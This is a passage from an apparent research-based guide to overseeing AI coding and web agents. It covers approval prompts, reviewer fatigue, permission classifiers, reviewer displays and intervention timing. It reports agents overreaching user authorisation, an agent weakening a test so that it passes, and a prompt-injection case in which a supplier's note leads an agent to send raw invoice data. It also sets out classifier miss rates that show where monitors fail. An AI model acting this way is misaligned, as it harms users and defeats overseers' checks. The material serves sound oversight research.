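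Companies rarely have good estimates of q, so they often escalate by category. Irreversible actions are an obvious category, and they seem to be rare. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) classified nearly a million actions by agents that use the company's models, and only 0.8 per cent appeared irreversible. A rule that escalated only these would interrupt the programmer once or twice in 200 actions. However, an AI model classified each action in isolation, so it could miss harm that builds up over several reversible steps.

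### Learning to defer

A system can also learn from past cases when to ask. In the basic version of learning to defer, which Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, summarise, the developer needs cases with a known correct answer and a record of what the person answered. One part of the system, the classifier, learns to judge cases. Another part, the rejector, learns which cases to hand over. Training penalises the classifier's mistakes on the cases the system keeps and the person's mistakes on the cases it hands over. The ideal rule is to ask whenever

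P(person is right | case) ≥ P(classifier's best answer is right | case).

If the classifier is 90 per cent sure that a command is harmless, and the programmer judges such commands correctly 80 per cent of the time, the system decides by itself because the classifier is more likely to be right. If the classifier is only 60 per cent sure about a change to the refund rules, and the programmer judges such changes correctly 85 per cent of the time, the system asks her. This rule treats all mistakes as equally bad, so a company that worries more about misses than false alarms has to give misses more weight.

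The basic version also assumes that people are equally reliable all day. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists who correctly cleared 82.7 per cent of normal mammograms in the early morning but 71.7 per cent in the late morning, so false alarms became more common. Tired reviewers may therefore refuse actions needlessly as well as approve them carelessly.

*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) includes the person's workload in the decision about whether to send them a case. The system counts the cases already sent to the person, and learns that asking about an easy case now may cause a mistake on a difficult one later. In one of the paper's example fatigue curves, the person's accuracy starts at 80 per cent, rises to 95 per cent as they warm up, and then falls towards 50 per cent. The developer also sets a minimum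 and maximum share of cases for the person, and training increases a penalty whenever the system goes outside that range.

On four sets of images, this method was more accurate than earlier ones that gave people the same share of the work. But the people were simulated, and they never recovered within a session, so the results cannot show when a reviewer should take a break.

Mou and colleagues use the person's recent record of right and wrong answers instead of a fatigue curve, so their system can respond when someone improves after lunch as well as when they tire. It can record whether the person was right only for cases it hands to them, and otherwise carries the last result forward. It did better than standard methods at classifying images, reading chest X-rays and detecting hate speech. The people in these tests were simulated too, although for the image classification test the researchers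 took the changes in accuracy from real annotators.

A company that oversees agents seldom finds out quickly whether an approval was right, so it would struggle to supply a record of each reviewer's accuracy. Planting errors for reviewers to catch would help, but one or two per session are far too few to track a reviewer's fatigue during that session.

### When more escalation lets more harm through

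Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, combines an automatic filter with a simulated reviewer who tires. Turan labelled 125 actions of a coding agent: 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval, and 31 as ones to block. The filter gave each action a risk score from 0 to 100 and escalated those that reached a threshold. The reviewer's reliability at review number n was

max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C)),

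where C is the number of reviews the person can do before tiring. With C = 25, the reviewer makes no mistakes in the first 25 reviews, catches 60 per cent of dangerous actions by the 45th, and stays at 20 per cent from the 65th onwards.

Dangerous actions get through if the filter allows them or if the tired reviewer approves them. When more actions are escalated, the filter misses fewer dangerous ones but the reviewer misses more. The table shows what share of actions to escalate so that the fewest dangerous ones get through.

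| Reviews before tiring (C) | Best share to escalate | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

This was a simulation with no human reviewers. Turan says the result follows from the assumption that reviewers become less reliable as they do more reviews. About two-thirds of the actions were dangerous, far more than in ordinary work, so a company should not adopt 64 or 72 per cent as a target. The filter also performed poorly on this set, because it could catch every dangerous action only by escalating almost everything.

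The order of reviews also matters. In Turan's model, an extra review does harm only by tiring the reviewer before she reaches a dangerous action. If the company batched the actions and showed her the riskiest first, escalating more of them would take more time but could not reduce the number of dangerous actions she catches. Approval prompts do not allow this, because they arrive in the order the agent works.

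Turan also asked an AI model to label the actions while playing three reviewers. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 of the 125 actions safe, and the cautious one only 45. Real people may disagree more or less, but a company has to decide how much risk it accepts before it can judge whether a filter escalates too many actions.

### Approving plans, approving actions and interrupting

Some coding agents can present a plan for approval before they start work. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of plans but only 3 per cent of prompts about single actions. Reviewing a plan is probably a better use of a person's attention than answering most single prompts. A plan covers many actions at once, and the reviewer sees it before she has clicked through dozens of prompts. It also raises questions she can answer from her own knowledge, such as whether to repair the old invoices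 too.

The 39 per cent refusal rate does not measure how many harmful plans users catch, though, since a user may reject a sound plan in favour of a different design. Plans also leave out details. "Remove the old test data" sounds fine, but the harm depends on which table the agent's command deletes. Approval of a plan is therefore a weak reason to allow every action under it.

In the February usage study, users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, and by about 750 sessions the share is over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in around 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent among people with around 10 sessions. A turn is the agent's work from the user's message until it stops. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in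 when necessary.

Another possible explanation is that experienced users give the agent harder tasks that need more correction, as Anthropic acknowledges. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have trusted the agent more from the start. Most interruptions do not seem intended to prevent harm. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32 per cent), or because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17 per cent).

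Agents also stop on their own to ask questions. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on the most complex tasks it asked more often than users interrupted it. In 35 per cent of stops it offered a choice between approaches, and in 11 per cent it asked for approval or confirmation. These questions take up the user's attention too, and Anthropic warns that some may be unnecessary or badly timed.

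Humans were less involved in harder tasks. Among agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models, 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67 per cent on highly complex ones. Both figures are upper limits, because the AI model that classified the actions sometimes labelled them as having human involvement when they had none.

Anthropic concludes that regulators should ask whether people can monitor agents and intervene, rather than require them to approve every action. The usage data fit this advice, but they cover one company's products, mostly in software. They also do not measure harm, so they cannot show that experienced users who watch and interrupt prevent more damage than beginners who approve each step. Watching also does little to stop an action that takes effect before anyone can react.

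### A classifier that decides in the user's place

Auto mode replaces most approval prompts in Claude Code with automatic decisions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how it sorted actions in March 2026:

1. Actions that cannot change anything, such as reading or searching files, go ahead. So do actions that match the user's own narrow allow-rules.
2. Edits to files inside the project go ahead without a check, because the user can review and reverse them later.
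3. Everything else, including shell commands and changes outside the project, goes to a classifier.

The classifier is a language model that reads the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot persuade it to approve an action. Its first stage gives a quick yes or no and blocks when in doubt. Its second stage reasons about whatever the first flagged before deciding.

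| | Acceptable actions blocked | Overreaching actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage removes most of the false alarms, but it also clears some actions that the first stage rightly flagged. In a session with 196 acceptable actions and four harmful ones, the first stage would flag about 20 actions, as many as the filter in the earlier example sent to the programmer. If the second stage reviewed them instead of her, the system would stop about 3.3 of the four harmful actions and block 0.8 acceptable ones, whereas she would have caught 0.54 of the harmful ones. The gap is large, though the comparison is rough because the figures come from different kinds of harmful action.

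The miss rate is less reliable than the false alarm rate. The false alarm rate comes from 10,000 actions in the work of Anthropic employees. The miss rate comes from only 52 real cases in which an agent went beyond what the user had authorised, so its margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way. Those cases entered the sample because an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so the sample leaves out any overreach that nobody noticed. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test on ambiguous requests, auto mode missed 81 per cent of excessive actions. Even among those that the classifier checked, the miss rate was 70 per cent.

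In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a user asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change, and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history. The user could have clarified in a few seconds whether they had agreed to that. This suggests asking people only when the danger is clear and the only doubt is whether they have given permission.

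When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. A false alarm therefore usually leads the agent to make one more attempt, without interrupting the user. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If no user is present, it stops.

Anthropic wrote in March that Claude Code's auto mode was arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully reviews every action. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) now lists it as the starting mode for terminal sessions on every plan. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and says that business users of auto mode submit about 25 per cent more code changes. But people who chose the mode may have been more productive already.

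### What the flagged sessions can show

Anthropic compared flagged sessions and found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3 per cent of manually approved sessions and 2.4 per cent of auto mode sessions. "Serious" meant a severity of at least 7 out of 10, such as deleting rows from a live database. Auto mode had the lower rate at every severity level Anthropic tested. The data cover May and June 2026 and include only accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic analyse their data.

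Anthropic did not report how many sessions it flagged in each mode. If its systems flagged 1 per cent of manual sessions and 3 per cent of auto mode sessions, serious harm would have been more common in auto mode, at 0.072 per cent of all sessions compared with 0.063 per cent in manual mode. The true flagging rates may instead be equal, or lower in auto mode, which would favour it even more. The comparison is useful evidence that auto mode did not obviously increase serious harm, but it does not establish that auto mode cut such harm by more than half.

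### Undoing actions and limiting them

Some harmful actions will pass both the filter and the reviewer, so the company also needs ways to reduce the damage. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents Caper, a system that makes an agent's commands reversible. Before a command is approved, Caper saves a snapshot of the agent's isolated workspace, runs the command there, and records what changed. An AI approver then compares the changes with the user's request. If it approves, the changes stay. Otherwise, Caper restores the snapshot and gives the agent the reason for the rejection.

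The researchers tested Caper on 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command ran a tool that deleted or overwrote a protected file. Harm occurred in 7.8 per cent of the tasks with Caper and in at least 35.3 per cent with each of six existing systems. Caper blocked 1 per cent of matching tasks in which the tool was harmless. The researchers designed the tasks and ran each once, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere. But the method needs no human attention for commands whose effects turn out to be harmless.

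Caper can restore only what is inside the workspace and could not recall an email or a payment, so it cuts off outside network access. Restoring a workspace also leaves the agent's bad plan in place. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) used an AI model to analyse 95 failed runs. The model classified only 35 as failures where restoring the agent's own state would have been enough, and 56 as failures caused by a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again. A restored agent can also repeat a payment it has already made.

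The company has to set limits beforehand on effects that nobody can undo. Suppose the four harmful actions in the earlier session are wrong refunds, and the payment system rejects any refund above £50, however tired the programmer is. On average, about 3.5 of the four still get past the filter and the programmer, but together they cost the company at most about £173.

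## Showing reviewers what they need to find a mistake

A refund limit caps the cost of the mistakes reviewers miss, and a better display of the agent's work may help them miss fewer. The programmer at the billing company could read the full record of a run, with every command, file and result, but a record of 200 actions is long. A summary takes a minute to read but can leave out the faulty step. For example, the summary "Corrected the refund calculation, all tests pass" is true even if the agent weakened a test to make it pass.

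### Long records and small errors

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three Microsoft Research studies of how people check Magentic-UI, an agent that uses websites on a person's behalf. The agent displays its plan, a description of each action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

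In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. Excluding attempts that ran out of time or hit technical faults, the person and the agent together got a wrong result in 1 of 9 attempts to order a pizza, 5 of 10 attempts to list a website's tuna appetisers, and 10 of 12 attempts to work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes.

The errors were small but changed the result. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them found the right answer. In the failed pizza order, the log listed three items as added to the basket, but the basket held only two. The participant believed the log. Another participant saw that the agent was not using the official website and decided to trust it anyway, which is the strong form of automation bias.

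Participants found the record wordy and repetitive, and many looked only at the final result unless something seemed odd. The researchers therefore tried three shorter displays in a second study: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with links to screenshots, and a "specification" that listed what a correct answer required and what the agent had assumed.

| Display | Right verdicts on wrong answers | Right verdicts on correct answers | Average time |
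|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 390 seconds |
| Text with links | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's steps looked reasonable. An agent can follow a sensible plan and still misread a page, and a flowchart shows the plan more clearly than the misreading. But participants also felt lost when a display separated the result from the steps that led to it. The ranking of the displays is uncertain because each was tested on its own set of tasks, with only 23 verdicts on wrong answers.

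### Faster reviews and misplaced confidence

The interface in the third study combined the specification with the full record. Each requirement had a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, and clicking on it took the reviewer to the relevant step. Twelve new participants judged finished runs in which half of the agent's answers were wrong. Each participant judged four runs with this interface and four with the plain record.

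The researchers reported the differences as effect sizes. An effect size expresses a difference in units of the ordinary spread between results:

effect size = (average with new display − average with old display) / standard deviation.

Participants who caught a wrong answer took 230 seconds on average with the new interface and 271 with the plain record. The 41-second difference is 0.67 standard deviations (one is about 62 seconds), or 0.65 after a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one.

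| Measure | Plain record | New interface | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right verdicts | 73% | 77% | 0.18 |
| Time to catch a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 |
| Time for all verdicts | 233 seconds | 221 seconds | −0.29 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 |

The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each display, and that the small gain in accuracy came entirely from a drop in false alarms, from two in 24 to none.

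The change in confidence is more worrying. With the plain record, participants who accepted an answer rated their confidence at 5.0 on average if the answer was correct and 3.6 if it was wrong, so low confidence was a useful warning. With the new interface, the averages were 4.7 and 4.8, so confidence no longer helped identify wrong answers. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green ticks caused this. They had prepared the ticks by hand from the agent's own record, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as met also got a tick.

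An effect size alone does not show whether a result could be due to chance. The 95 per cent interval for the 0.85 runs from 0.01 to 1.88, or from almost no effect to a very large one. It is based on 11 missed errors per display, and because some of these came from the same person, the interval is probably too narrow. The interval for the −0.65 runs from about −1.5 to 0.1, so the interface may not have saved any time. The interval for accuracy runs from −0.52 to 0.94, so accuracy may have improved or declined. The study gives good reason to measure confidence whenever a display changes, but its estimate is too imprecise to predict how much confidence will change.

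### When the idea of a correct result changes

Some of the aquarium answers had no single correct value, because the aquarium charged different prices on different days. The three participants who noticed this wanted different calculations, using the average, highest or weekend price. The agent also had to guess whether the family lived in Washington State. It assumed they did not on the aquarium's website, where visitors tick a box to claim residency, but assumed they did on the website of a children's museum, which listed all its prices on one page.

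Participants also changed their goals as they went along. Several added dishes to an order after seeing the menu, and one switched to comparing restaurants when the first restaurant's website failed. Another noticed that the agent had found only five of six tuna recipes and called this "probably good enough". That participant may have made a considered choice, or may have lowered their standard to match what was on the screen, as in Simon's account of satisficing.

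A display can help by listing the assumptions that affect the result. At the billing company, the agent might assume that a refund paid in March for a February order belongs on the February invoice. The accountant might care about that choice even if the programmer doesn't. Asking the reviewer about every such choice would use up her attention, but a list lets her pick out the one she disagrees with. Participants also wanted to go back to a particular step, change it and let the agent continue from there.

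Catch rates are also harder to measure when reviewers change their criteria. A reviewer who accepts the March refund may have missed an error or may have a different rule in mind. Asking reviewers to write down their criteria before they see the result would make later changes easier to detect, though it would not prevent them.

### Four ways to ask for approval

Some harmful actions look innocent unless the reviewer knows what came before. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an outside auditor. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so nothing in the request itself looks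 wrong.

The researchers compared four interfaces:

- a short description of the action
- the description plus its exact details, such as the file and recipient
- these details plus the user's original restriction and a log of every event in time order
- a "ledger" with the same facts as the log, plus a statement that connects them, such as that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor.

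The ledger did not include a verdict. Eighty unpaid volunteers took part, 20 for each interface. Each made 12 decisions, six of them on unsafe requests, for a total of 960.

| Interface | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests refused | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 8.3% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 10.0% | 23 seconds |
| Log in time order | 32.5% | 12.5% | 39 seconds |
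| Ledger | 24.2% | 14.2% | 33 seconds |

Reviewers with more information refused more requests of both kinds, but they also became better at telling the two kinds apart. In the signal detection model, the distance d between them rises from about 1.3 with the short description to 1.6 with the log and 1.8 with the ledger.

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers the facts, and the benefit of organising them is less certain. After adjusting for differences such as task length, Hossain and colleagues estimate that the ledger reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the 95 per cent interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. Reviewers decided about five seconds faster with the ledger.

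The ledger did not help with violations that depended on a chain of steps. Reviewers approved seven of 30 such requests with the log and the same number with the ledger. A single sentence may compress such a chain too much, and the researchers suggest showing how each file led to the next.

Reviewers spent 17 seconds longer per request with the ledger than with the short description, and the share of unsafe requests they caught was 31 percentage points higher. If one request in 100 were unsafe and these rates still held, each additional catch would take about an hour and a half of extra reading. If a filter had first raised the share of unsafe requests to 16 per cent, as in the earlier example of the billing agent, each would take about six minutes. The rates might not hold in ordinary work, because half the requests in the study were unsafe, which gave reviewers far more reason to stay alert.

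The ledger's statements were correct in the study, but in real use software has to work them out by tracking which files the agent made from which. When the researchers tested their tracking software separately, it detected 107 of 120 violations. They also let it block actions without a reviewer. For one agent, this reduced the number of attacked runs with unsafe effects from 52 to 6 out of 120, while the number of legitimate tasks completed fell from 104 to 100 out of 120. This supports letting software block clear violations and sending a person the cases where its evidence is incomplete. How reviewers respond to a confident but wrong statement remains to be tested.

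### Critiques written by AI

Another aid is a critique, in which an AI model lists possible faults in a piece of work for the reviewer to check. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues tested this at OpenAI on summaries of stories and articles (*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, 2022). Reviewers who saw eight critiques by a model found about 50 per cent more faults than reviewers working alone, in about the same time. When the writer of a summary had deliberately hidden a fault in it, reviewers found the fault 45 per cent of the time with critiques and 27 per cent without. The share of their criticisms that were valid hardly changed (71 and 73 per cent), so they were not just accepting whatever the model suggested.

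Two years later, OpenAI tested the idea on code. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT, then compared human reviewers with CriticGPT, a model trained to write critiques. The reviewers typically had five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each example, but the model caught substantially more of the bugs. It also reported more bugs that did not exist. Reviewers who edited its critiques were more thorough than reviewers working alone and reported fewer nonexistent bugs than the model alone.

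McAleese and colleagues found that critiques with more claims were more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include imaginary bugs and trivial complaints. They also warn that critics can introduce consistent biases of their own. Their code samples were short and did not involve work across several files, so the results do not transfer directly to an agent's long record.

In a more recent experiment, Jain and colleagues tested which parts of an AI's help are useful by giving people different amounts of assistance in judging sentences that an AI rater was unsure about. Accuracy was 69.3 per cent without assistance, and showing only search results and quotations from sources raised it to 73.3 per cent. This evidence raised accuracy from 71.3 to 79.3 per cent on sentences the AI rater had judged correctly, and did not lower it on sentences the rater had misjudged.

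Adding the AI rater's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86 per cent when the verdict was right, but made people significantly less accurate than unassisted raters when it was wrong. The two effects roughly cancelled out. Participants relied on the wrong verdicts despite several warnings that the assistant could mislead them. These results fit earlier research that *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking them took less effort than solving the task. People can quickly check a quotation against its source, but a fluent argument may take them longer to check than the original claim.

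The benefit also faded with practice. When Jain and colleagues later returned to the same pool of raters, unassisted accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1 to 82.7 per cent. The evidence no longer made a significant difference on the difficult sentences, and adding the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence now made people less accurate.

Even a correct critique can distract reviewers from other faults. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) reports a feasibility study suggesting that a detailed AI critique influences which issues human reviewers consider. If a critic lists five untidy lines in the billing repair, the programmer may not think to ask about refunds. As with other AI suggestions, she should see the critique only after noting her own concerns. Each claim in it should link to the relevant line or test result.

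### Making the reviewer stop and think

Mitchell and colleagues propose "strategic friction", which means deliberately adding steps that make an overseer think. They suggest four forms:

- The overseer records a view before seeing the agent's recommendation.
- The overseer decides whether and when to see the AI's output.
- At high-stakes moments, the overseer answers a question such as what assumption the approval rests on.
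- The overseer explicitly verifies something before the agent takes a consequential action.

They argue for these steps but do not test them in the paper. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested similar questions on 214 people who used AI for writing tasks. The AI produced a plan and a draft. Before reviewing the draft, one group answered questions about the assumptions behind the plan. Another group considered how the result would change if a key step were different. A third group did both, and a fourth did neither.

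The questions about assumptions reduced over-reliance most, without increasing mental effort. Combining them with the "what if" questions may not have helped, and may even have done harm. Participants considered the "what if" questions more helpful, so a company that asked its staff which kind to use could pick the less effective one. Ghosh and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, in which the prompts that reduced over-reliance most were often the ones people found frustrating or cumbersome.

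Friction does not always work. *AI Watchdog* cites a study in which 373 people judged the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. Three interventions that added friction failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations, and they were especially ineffective for people who do not enjoy demanding thinking.

None of these experiments involved someone answering approval prompts all day. If every prompt came with a question, the programmer might soon type "looks fine" without thinking. At 20 seconds each, the questions would also add 67 minutes to a session with 200 prompts, but less than seven minutes if only 20 prompts reached her. It therefore makes sense to reserve them for actions that are hard to undo. A fixed delay, such as disabling the approve button for ten seconds, is weaker because she can spend the time looking at another window.

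### Testing a new display

A company can test a display with planted errors, but it needs to measure accuracy, false alarms, time and confidence in the same test. With time alone, the Microsoft interface looks like a success. The test could work as follows:

1. Randomly assign reviewers to the old or new display, and give both groups the same mixture of planted errors and acceptable actions.
2. Record the catch rate and the false alarm rate separately, because overall accuracy can rise while the catch rate stays the same.
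3. Record the time for every decision, including the wrong ones.
4. Ask reviewers how likely they think it is that their decision is right, before telling them the answer.
5. Include some cases where the display's own summary, tick or critique is wrong.
6. Repeat the test after a few weeks of use, since practice can change which display works best.

The Brier score is a simple measure of confidence. It is the average of

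(stated probability − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 if the decision was right and 0 if it was wrong. A reviewer who is 90 per cent sure scores 0.01 when right and 0.81 when wrong, so lower scores are better. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, the score was 0.164 with the log and 0.143 with the ledger. The company should also compare average confidence in correct and mistaken approvals, especially if it sends uncertain approvals to a second reviewer. If reviewers are equally confident in both, the second reviewer will seldom see the mistakes.

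Such a test needs more cases than most studies have had. Suppose the true rates of unsafe approval are 32.5 per cent with one display and 24.2 per cent with another, the rates observed with the log and the ledger. The company then needs about 455 unsafe requests per display to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. That is nearly four times the 120 in that study. It needs even more if each reviewer judges several requests.

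## Acting when the human answer comes late

A reviewer can recognise a mistake and still be too late to prevent it. Suppose the billing agent takes two actions a second and starts deleting the wrong records. If the programmer needs six seconds to notice and stop it, the agent completes 12 actions in the meantime. In general,

actions completed = actions per second × (time to notice + time to decide + time for the stop to take effect).

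A good display shortens the first two delays but cannot remove them. The company can also slow the agent down. If the agent took one action every ten seconds, it would complete at most one before the same programmer stopped it.

### How long people take to step in

Some of the best measurements of how quickly people respond come from automated driving, where a car signals the driver to take over when it reaches a situation it can't handle. Takeover time runs from the signal, or from the appearance of the hazard, until the driver brakes, steers or presses a button. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined results from 129 experiments, which had 4,556 participants in total. The average takeover time was 2.72 seconds, but averages under different conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. An agent that takes two actions a second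 would complete about five actions in 2.72 seconds and nearly 40 in 19.79 seconds.

The drivers who took almost 20 seconds had a 60-second countdown, so they had little reason to hurry. In general, people took over more slowly when they had more time. The table shows how this and other conditions changed the average takeover time within experiments.

| Condition | Change in takeover time |
|---|---|
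| A long time limit instead of a short one | +1.35 seconds |
| Using a handheld device | +1.33 seconds |
| Taking over for the second time instead of the first | −1.00 second |
| A sound instead of a purely visual request | −1.41 seconds |

The last figure comes from five or fewer experiments. Nearly all the experiments used simulators, and the averages left out drivers who never reacted. The averages also don't show how well drivers responded, and some fast responses were dangerous swerves or hard braking. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) calculated an average response time of only 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers reported by four car manufacturers.

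Liang and colleagues argue that when a car needs its driver to take over, it should allow for the expected takeover time plus a buffer. In the studies they compared, drivers took over after 2.65 seconds on average, and the recommended time limits left a further 6 seconds. Drivers need the extra time because, after first touching the brake, they still have to work out what is happening and steer around the hazard. But they may treat a very early request as a false alarm.

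These times do not transfer to software agents. A driver is already in the seat, can usually see the hazard, and responds with a practised movement. The programmer may be in a meeting when the prompt appears, and has to reconstruct what the agent did before she can judge it. But a software agent can often pause safely while she thinks, which a car on a motorway can't do. The causes of delay probably transfer better. A sound should attract the programmer's attention sooner than a silent notification, and she should respond faster if she has practised stopping the agent.

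### Matching late feedback to an action

Late feedback causes a different problem in training, because the agent may have taken several more actions by the time the feedback arrives. Knox and Stone addressed this in 2009 with TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement). A person watches the agent and signals approval or disapproval, and the agent learns to predict what signal each action would receive. As *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021) explains, TAMER uses a probability distribution of human delays to estimate which action the person meant. The calculation is

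credit for an action = F(time since it started) − F(time since it ended),

where F(d) is the probability that a person responds within d seconds. The credit is therefore the probability that the person was responding to that action. In the version that *Prosody as a Teaching Signal for Agent Learning* (2024) describes, the system multiplies the person's signal by this credit and uses the result to update its prediction for the action.

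Suppose the billing agent opens a file, deletes a log and lists a folder, taking half a second over each. The programmer presses "bad" just as the third action ends. *Deep TAMER* (2017), which extended the method to agents that learn from more complex inputs, compared two assumptions about human delay. One was a gamma distribution, which here makes a delay of about a quarter of a second most likely and gives an average of 0.56 seconds. The other was a uniform distribution, in which every delay from 0.28 to 4 seconds is equally likely. They divide the credit as follows:

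| Action | Time before the signal | Credit, gamma | Credit, uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| List a folder | 0 to 0.5 seconds | 53% | 6% |
| Delete a log | 0.5 to 1 second | 34% | 13% |
| Open a file | 1 to 1.5 seconds | 10% | 13% |
| Anything earlier | More than 1.5 seconds | 3% | 67% |

If the signal is −1, the gamma distribution assigns −0.53 to the harmless listing and only −0.34 to the deletion. This error is random if different actions follow the deletion on different occasions. Over many signals, the blame is then spread across those actions, while the deletion receives its share each time. But if the agent always lists the folder after deleting a log, the error is systematic.

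The method suits quick reactions to behaviour that a person can see. In *Deep TAMER*, nine people trained agents to play a bowling game, and after seven minutes of training the agents on average played better than their trainers. The method helps much less if a customer complains about an invoice weeks later. Even if the developer knew which hour contained the cause, an agent taking two actions a second would have taken 7,200 actions in that hour, and dividing the blame equally would give each action about 0.01 per cent. The company would do better to record which code change produced each invoice, so that it can trace a complaint to a specific action.

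### People can blame the wrong decision

Overseers have a similar problem when they learn from late results. *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (Parakh and Feigh, 2026) studied this with a naval battle game. Players divided five aircraft between defending their own carrier and attacking the enemy's. They made a decision every minute for up to seven minutes, with advice from one AI system on defence and another on attack, and saw the final score at the end. The analysis covers 26 of the 30 participants, who each played six games.

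The timing of the defence affected scores most. Players tended to score higher if they sent defending aircraft late and gradually, but the defence adviser recommended sending them immediately and together. Players therefore did best when they recognised that this advice was poor. The timing of the attack had a smaller effect.

Players who kept the same defence often switched from attacking early to attacking late after a bad game, but were more likely to keep attacking early after a good one (p = 0.002). Some players did change their defence, but heavy losses tended to make them more cautious, even though the best defence was fairly risky. Parakh and Feigh suggest that players associated losing with too little defence and held back their attack, which was the easiest thing to change.

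The explanation is plausible, but the evidence is limited. The published standard errors imply that the main comparison of attack timing uses only 27 transitions between games. The experiment had no group with immediate feedback, so it can't show that delay caused the mistakes, and players could also see a running score. The "best" defence was the one that did best in these particular games. The researchers have not yet analysed what players said about their reasoning.

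At the billing company, a programmer who hears about wrong refunds at the end of the month might forbid the agent from running shell commands, when the cause was that her instructions never mentioned cancelled orders. Parakh and Feigh recommend interfaces that show how much each decision contributed to the outcome. Before deciding what to fix, the programmer could also rerun the job on a test copy, once with only the instructions changed and once with only the permissions changed.

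### Learning from interventions

If a person blocks an action before it happens, the developer knows exactly which action the person objected to. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, used such decisions to train software that could take over from the person. They tested the method on three Atari video games, and defined a "catastrophe" in each, such as moving the paddle too close to the bottom of the screen in Pong. The method works as follows:

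1. A person watches every frame of a slowed-down game. If the agent proposes a catastrophic action, the person replaces it with a safe one and the agent receives a penalty.
2. The system records each proposed action and whether the person blocked it.
3. The researchers train a classifier, called the Blocker, to imitate these decisions. They set its threshold low enough to avoid missing catastrophes, even if it also blocks some harmless actions.
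4. The Blocker replaces the person, and the game returns to normal speed.

The person watched for 4.5 hours, and the Blocker then supervised the agent for 12 to 24 hours. Agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game without oversight, but none in Pong or Space Invaders with it. In Road Runner, where the catastrophes were more varied, oversight cut deaths by a factor of 50, from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame.

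Agents that were penalized for catastrophes but not blocked from causing them never stopped completely, even when the penalty was large. In Pong, the researchers traced this to forgetting, because an agent that had avoided catastrophes for a while had to cause some again to relearn how bad they were. The Blocker prevented these repeated catastrophes by staying in place permanently. In Pong, it also worked on other agents, including one previously rewarded for causing catastrophes. In Road Runner, though, an agent found catastrophic actions that the Blocker wrongly allowed.

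The method needs a lot of human labour when catastrophes are rare. Suppose a developer needs 1,000 examples of dangerous actions, and a person takes two seconds to judge each action. If one action in 100 is dangerous, the person has to judge 100,000 actions, which takes about 56 hours. If one in 10,000 is dangerous, it takes about 5,600 hours, or nearly three years of full-time work. Saunders and colleagues concluded that their version would need years of human time for other Atari games.

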